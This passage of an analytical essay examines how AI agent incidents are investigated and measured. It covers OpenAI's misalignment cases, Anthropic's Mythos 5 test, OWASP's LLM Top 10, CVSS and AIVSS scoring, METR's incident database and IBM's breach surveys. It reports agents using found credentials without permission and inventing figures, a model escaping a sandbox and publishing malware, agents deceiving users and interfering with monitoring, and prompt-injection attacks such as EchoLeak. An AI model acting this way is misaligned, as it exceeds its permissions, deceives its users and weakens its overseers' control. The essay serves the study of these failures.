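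The framework does fill a gap. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed a case in which agents took over a dormant German wiki, saying it wasn't a security incident. Such a case could now be reported as misalignment.

One of the six cases that OpenAI published with the framework closely resembles the invented example of Omar and his supplier's invoices. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that a user asked for some earnings figures, and the model searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. This is more worrying for ordinary operators than most of what happened in the hacking tests, because the request was so routine. OpenAI warns that the six cases don't show how often such incidents happen.

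*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on aviation accident investigation to group the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did. The researchers don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

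Their scheme fits the Mythos 5 test fairly well:

| Kind of factor | In the Mythos 5 test | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Possibly training that left the model too eager to finish its task | Anthropic |
| Contextual | The open connection, the false statement that there was none, no limits on targets | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Cognitive error | Treating real systems as simulated, then publishing the package | Nobody directly, only through the other two |

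The table's main benefit is its last column, which matches each repair to someone who can make it. But an investigator needs a lot of information to fill in the table. Ezell and colleagues tried their scheme on EchoLeak and could only guess at the cognitive error, because Microsoft had not published Copilot's logs, Copilot's reasoning or the details of the repair. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the company's analysis of that run.

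The scheme has no obvious place for a management decision. None of the four system factors that Ezell and colleagues describe covers OpenAI's choice to restart its tests on 7 July. But they say their list is not exhaustive, and the aviation scheme they cite has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation as a whole. Adding those two levels would make their scheme more useful for cases like California's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still "nascent", so there is time to add them.

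### Does "misalignment" explain or excuse?

Anthropic has revised its explanation of its own incidents. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, attributed them to both kinds of failure. In September the company withdrew its July assessment and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

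The experiments behind that reversal provide the best argument that misalignment explains the incidents. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a statement that the systems were real.

The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. If the model had acted only because it was misinformed,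 the added evidence should have changed its behavior more.

Models also behaved differently under similar conditions. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The test's misconfiguration can't explain that gap, or an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

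The best argument on the other side is that "misalignment" only restates the problem. The model is said to have published malware because it was misaligned, and the evidence that it was misaligned is that it published malware. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the behaviour and found no single root cause, so the word alone explains very little.

The more specific diagnoses are more useful because they can be tested and shown to be wrong. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also suspected that the model continued partly because it had already started. If so, the effect of reminding it of the task's limits should fade quickly, and it did. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came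 three turns earlier.

Whether misalignment excuses a developer is a separate question. The strongest argument that it does is that nobody knows how to train a model that never does this. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe, and every large developer has the same problem. As with prompt injection, a developer is not negligent merely because it has failed to solve a problem that nobody has solved.

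The strongest reply comes from California's case. Bonta calls the attack the "predictable result" of OpenAI's internal culture, meaning that people chose speed over safety. The choices he has in mind are concrete, such as restarting a test, though "culture" can be as vague an explanation as "misalignment". If developers know that their models may attack strangers, they have more reason to contain them. Similarly, the owner of a dog that has bitten people before can't use the difficulty of training dogs as an excuse. In the Hand formula, a known tendency to misbehave raises P, the probability of harm, so the developer must take more precautions.

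The reply is the stronger argument where containment was feasible. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. A model that stopped at the first sign of a real company would also have prevented most of the harm, so the open connection and the model's behaviour were both causes, but the model's behaviour doesn't remove responsibility for the open connection.

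Some precautions against the model's behaviour also take little effort. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of its target going down, so it never went looking for other companies. Now that Anthropic has published this result, testers have little excuse for leaving out such an instruction.

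## What incident records and severity scores measure

OpenAI's six misalignment cases don't show how often agents misbehave, as the company warned. A larger collection of incidents wouldn't show this either, because it would contain only what somebody noticed and published. A severity score usually describes a flaw in general, not the damage it could do at a particular company, so it may not show which failures matter most there.

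### How OWASP ranked the risks

A widely used ranking is the Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM stands for large language model) from OWASP (2026). The third version came out in August 2026:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data |
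| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | It has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A component from outside is faulty or malicious |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts what the model learns from |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up costs or block other users |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong output leads to a wrong decision or action |
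| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users can extract the system prompt and similar material |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The software that retrieves documents has flaws |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output too much |

Earlier versions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied entirely on the votes of hundreds of practitioners. For the 2026 version, OWASP also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Software sorted the records by type, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to use. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project leaders' reason was that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgement, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*.

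An invented example shows what such weights do. Four risks each get a score out of 100 from the vote and another from the incidents:

combined score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 72.5 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 67.5 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 47.5 |
| D | 40 | 90 | 52.5 |

D overtakes C because it is 50 points ahead on incidents and only 10 behind in the vote. With these weights, a lead on incidents outweighs a deficit in the vote only if it is more than three times as large. A finishes first despite coming last on incidents, but B would finish first if the vote counted for less than about 69%.

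OWASP can't have averaged ranks in this way. Sensitive information disclosure is the only entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agree, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), so it presumably came second in both, for an average rank of 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote but no higher than eleventh on incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and it would have lost first place. OWASP must have combined something finer than ranks, such as scores or tiers, or adjusted the result by judgement.

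A risk's rank also depends on the other risks on the list. Improper output handling fell to last place even though OWASP widened its definition. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it had become more urgent. The entry now covers software that automatically loads outside resources mentioned in a model's answer. EchoLeak used this route, so an operator who addressed only the top five entries could leave it open.

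### Why prompt injection still ranks first

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to what it calls a defense effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the OWASP report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

Successful defences make a danger look smaller than it is, so a low number of incidents doesn't show that the defences were unnecessary. Tests of agents give some support to the idea that defences are keeping the number low, because some recent models resist nearly all old attacks. If most real attackers send simple, familiar prompt injections, the defences probably stop most of them.

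This explanation for the low count is weaker for attackers who adapt to the defences, since they beat most of those that Nasr and colleagues tested. If many skilled attackers were trying, some should be succeeding, so the low count would need another explanation.

One possible explanation is under-reporting. A company may not notice that an email hijacked its assistant, especially if the assistant's reply hides the attack. A company that does notice may fix its settings without telling anyone, and a vulnerability database has no obvious place for one firm's badly configured assistant. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers selling in the European Union have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but the rule covers products, not how a customer deploys an agent (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*).

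Some injections may also be recorded under another name. EchoLeak began with a prompt injection, disclosed sensitive information and depended on improper output handling, but the official records list it as command injection. If OWASP's software gave each incident only one label, it could easily have counted a case like this under the second or tenth entry instead of the first. The 1,075 records that lacked detail could include more injections, since short notices often give an attack's result but not its method.

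The other possible explanation is that practitioners overestimate the danger. Patel observes that the vote measures people's worries, while the incidents show what has gone wrong. Practitioners have ranked prompt injection first in three consecutive votes, and a widely discussed threat is easy to vote for. Even EchoLeak has no known victims. Attackers may also have easier methods, such as the start-up commands that MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE planted at cryptocurrency firms.

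All three explanations predict a short public record, so making the record longer won't separate them. They differ on how many attempts and successes an investigator would find inside companies:

| Explanation | Attempts | Successes found by an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Defences hide the risk | Many | Few |
| Companies under-report | Many | Many |
| Practitioners overestimate | Few | Few |

To fill in this table, researchers would need a random sample of companies that use AI applications. Each company would have to provide logs of the outside text its application had read, and the researchers would search the logs for injections, including ones nobody had noticed. They would also need to compare well-protected applications with poorly protected ones that face similar attackers. If defences explain the low count, the poorly protected applications should suffer many more successful attacks.

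Invicti goes too far in claiming, without such data, that low incident counts mean the defences are working. Under-reporting and mislabelling probably explain more of the gap than OWASP allows, because both are common with ordinary breaches and prompt injection leaves less evidence than most attacks. Ranking prompt injection first is still reasonable, since it has no complete fix and can let an attacker use an assistant's permissions against its owner. But that ranking rests on how the attack works and what it could do, and the 6,639 incidents add little support.

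Misinformation is the opposite case. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident records, which moved it up two places. Wrong answers are easy to notice and newsworthy, so the records may overstate their share of incidents. Voters may equally have underrated the risk because they were thinking of a chatbot that misinforms one reader, whereas an agent's wrong answer can now change a live system. Meta's March incident, in which an employee followed an agent's bad advice, fits the misinformation entry better than any other entry.

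### How CVSS scores a vulnerability

OWASP's incident tally counts every record equally. Security teams generally compare the severity of individual vulnerabilities using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Scores range from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or higher is "critical". Microsoft gave EchoLeak a score of 9.3 under CVSS version 3.1.

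The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, and each answer has a number:

| Question | Answer for EchoLeak | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Does success need special conditions? | No | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidential data can leak? | A lot | 0.56 |
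| How far can the attacker alter data? | A little | 0.22 |
| Can the attacker disrupt the service? | No | 0 |

The first four values measure how easy the attack is, and the last three measure its impact. The scorer also decides whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. For EchoLeak it does, and the standard then uses these formulas:

- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89
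- combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.657
- impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 4.72
- score = 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72) ≈ 9.3

The decimals make the score look more exact than it is. EchoLeak worked only after an employee had asked Copilot a question, which Microsoft evidently did not count as a required user action. A scorer who did count it would change the fourth value to 0.62, lowering the score to 8.2 and the rating from "critical" to "high".

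### What CVSS leaves out

CVSS was designed for ordinary software, where the same input usually produces the same result. A language model may follow instructions in a malicious email on one run and ignore them on the next. The closest CVSS metric covers whether an attack needs special conditions, and it has only two possible values, so a prompt injection that works 90% of the time could get the same score as one that works 5% of the time. The success rate may also change when the developer retrains the model, even if the surrounding code stays the same.

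The published score also doesn't reflect what a particular installation can reach. EchoLeak scores 9.3 whether a firm's Copilot can read its merger plans or only its canteen menus. CVSS does let each firm adjust the score for its own circumstances. If a firm whose Copilot can read only the menus marks confidentiality as unimportant, its score drops to 7.6, which still counts as "high" even though no sensitive data is exposed. The adjustment has no entry for an assistant's tools or credentials, and many firms never adjust the score.

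The third omission is flaws in the models themselves. A CVE entry describes a weakness in a product, which the maker can normally fix. A model's tendency to follow instructions in emails has no such fix and no score of its own, though thousands of products built on similar models share it. Misaligned actions fit this system even less well. Nobody attacked Replit's customer, so a scorer couldn't record where the attacker was or whether the attacker had an account.

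### OWASP's proposed score for AI

OWASP has a proposal for filling some of these gaps, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The 2025 draft, version 0.5, starts from the CVSS score. The scorer then grades ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1, including its autonomy, its tools, its memory and how unpredictable its behaviour is. Adding the grades gives an agent score from 0 to 10, and the final score is:

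AIVSS = (CVSS + agent score) / 2 × threat factor

The threat factor is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and slightly less if they are not.

Copilot could do little on its own, so suppose a scorer gives it 4 out of 10. Even with a threat factor of 1, EchoLeak's AIVSS score would be 6.65, below its CVSS score of 9.3. Because the formula takes an average, a vulnerability in an AI application with modest powers scores lower than it would under CVSS alone, although it is no less serious. A security team that sorted AIVSS and CVSS scores in one list could repair the wrong flaw first.

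The ten features cover tools and unpredictability, which CVSS does not. But three grades describe a success rate only coarsely, and an assistant that can write to one calendar might get the same grade for tool use as one that can write to every calendar in the company.

Validating such a score would require testing at least whether people who score the same incidents independently reach similar results, and whether higher scores go with more frequent attacks or larger losses. The 2025 draft includes neither test, and its weights rest on expert judgement. Invicti reports that the 2026 Top 10 links its entries to AIVSS and eight other frameworks. These links make AIVSS easier to use but don't validate its scores.

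### METR's database of agent incidents

METR grades the agent's behaviour instead of the software's flaws. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. In June 2026 it held 44:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
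| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades each incident on overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user.

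Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people investigating it or trying to shut it down. The model Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. For overreach, it considers how hard it would have been for a human to do what the agent did.

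Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no incidents in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, although OpenAI has since disclosed that some of its agents interfered with monitoring.

The tiers help a developer decide how closely to watch an agent, but they are a poor measure of harm. Replit's agent deleted a database using access it already had, which took no skill, so it might get a fairly low grade for overreach. An agent that cleverly escapes a sandbox and then does nothing might get a higher one. Cyber capability also affects the grade directly, because a model that is better at hacking can do things that a human would find harder. A rise in grades could therefore mean that models have become more skilled, more inclined to overstep, or both.

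METR acknowledges gaps in its collection of incidents. It found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept the 18 incidents that looked most interesting after a quick review. It used a language model to search public documents for the others, and many of those documents gave few details. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Nearly half of the incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. Seven of those involve Opus 4.7, which also helped grade the incidents. Having people regrade a sample would show whether the model graded its own incidents too leniently.

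The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses five warning levels for loss of control, starting at 0 for normal, and gives a set of recent incidents a collective rating of Level 2. METR grades each incident separately by the oversight it would have required, so a grade on one scale can't be converted to the other.

### IBM's survey of breached companies

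METR's incidents come mostly from AI developers. Evidence about ordinary companies comes from IBM's yearly report on the cost of data breaches, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews security staff and executives. AI has been part of it for two years. IBM (2025) and IBM (2026) give these shares of companies with an AI-related breach, and ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports the 2026 figure on access controls:

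| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Had a breach of AI models or applications | 13% | more than 20% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |

Access controls are rules on who or what may use a model and the data and tools connected to it. The 92% is hard to interpret alone, because most victims will lack a precaution that hardly anyone takes, whether or not it works. ASIS International reports that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI at all. If the other 60% had none, victims of AI-related breaches were still much more likely than other organisations to lack them.

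If 20% of the 602 organisations had an AI-related breach, that is about 120, of which 110 lacked proper controls and 10 had them. In the whole sample, about 361 organisations had no controls and 241 had some. By this rough calculation, an AI-related breach affected about 31% of organisations without controls (110 / 361) and 4% of those with them (10 / 241).

The true effect of access controls is probably smaller. "Proper" controls and controls "at all" are different standards, and an organisation that has just suffered a breach is more likely to admit that its controls weren't proper. Companies with good controls may also be careful in other ways. Even so, the result is consistent with the six agencies' advice on permissions. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) also reports that the choice between an open-source and a proprietary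 model made almost no difference.

### A share of breaches is not a rate

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that all 602 organisations surveyed had suffered a breach of some kind, so neither the 13% nor the 20% is the chance that a company will suffer an AI-related breach.

The share can even rise while the risk falls. In an invented country with 10,000 companies:

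| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that use AI applications | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Companies with any breach | 1,000 | 500 |
| Companies with an AI-related breach | 130 | 100 |
| AI-related share of breached companies | 13% | 20% |
| Rate among all companies | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Rate among companies that use AI | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The share of breaches involving AI could rise from 13% to 20%, as in IBM's survey, because other breaches fell faster, even as the risk to a company that uses AI fell by more than half. The real trend could just as well be much worse than the survey suggests, if breaches of every kind became more common. The survey can't show which of these happened because it covers only organisations that were breached, about 600 each year.

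IBM also found that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, which it called "AI-enabled", and reported this as a 56% increase over the previous year. If the increase refers to the share of breaches, the share rose from about 16% to 25%. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* describes the 56% as an increase in AI-driven attacks. That would be right only if the total number of malicious breaches had stayed the same, and even then only for successful attacks.

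Shadow AI refers to AI tools that employees use without their company's approval. Whether incidents involving it rose or fell between 2025 and 2026 depends on what the reported percentages are shares of. In the 2025 survey, 20% of all 600 organisations, or 120, had such incidents, according to ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*. The blog AI Central instead treats the 20% as a share of AI-related breaches, and writes that it doubled to 43%. If the 43% is a share of the roughly 120 organisations with AI-related breaches in 2026, it means about 52 organisations, less than half as many as in 2025. If it is a share of all 602 organisations, it means about 259, more than twice as many.

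### Which denominators are missing

To estimate the chance of a failure, an analyst has to divide the number of failures by the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. AISI's July result does this, with unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Records from actual use almost never do:

| Record | What it counts | What to divide it by | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's incidents | Published incidents of each type | Applications in use and attacks on them | Operators and security vendors |
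| METR's database | Selected misaligned actions | All the tasks that the agents carried out | Developers |
| IBM's survey | AI-related breaches among breached companies | All companies that use AI applications | Insurers or government surveys |

The incident rate depends on how many tasks the agents carried out, and that number is missing. If the agents behind METR's 44 incidents carried out 44,000 tasks, there was one incident per thousand tasks. If they carried out 44 million, there was one per million. A company that gives an agent 10,000 tasks a day would have about ten incidents a day at the first rate and about one every hundred days at the second. Neither rate includes incidents that nobody recorded.

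Developers could supply the most useful denominator because they know how many tasks their agents complete. They may not want competitors to see that number, but they could publish the rate of incidents per million tasks for each product, measured with its usual safeguards on. OpenAI's reporting framework doesn't require this rate. Publishing it would also help readers tell whether a rise in reported cases came from worse models or greater use.

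An operator can estimate its own failure rate by checking a random sample of finished tasks. If n randomly chosen tasks contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, with 95% confidence. If a check of 300 tasks finds no failures, the rate could therefore still be about 1%, or 100 failures a day at the company with 10,000 tasks a day. To bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000, the operator would have to check about 30,000 tasks and find no failures.
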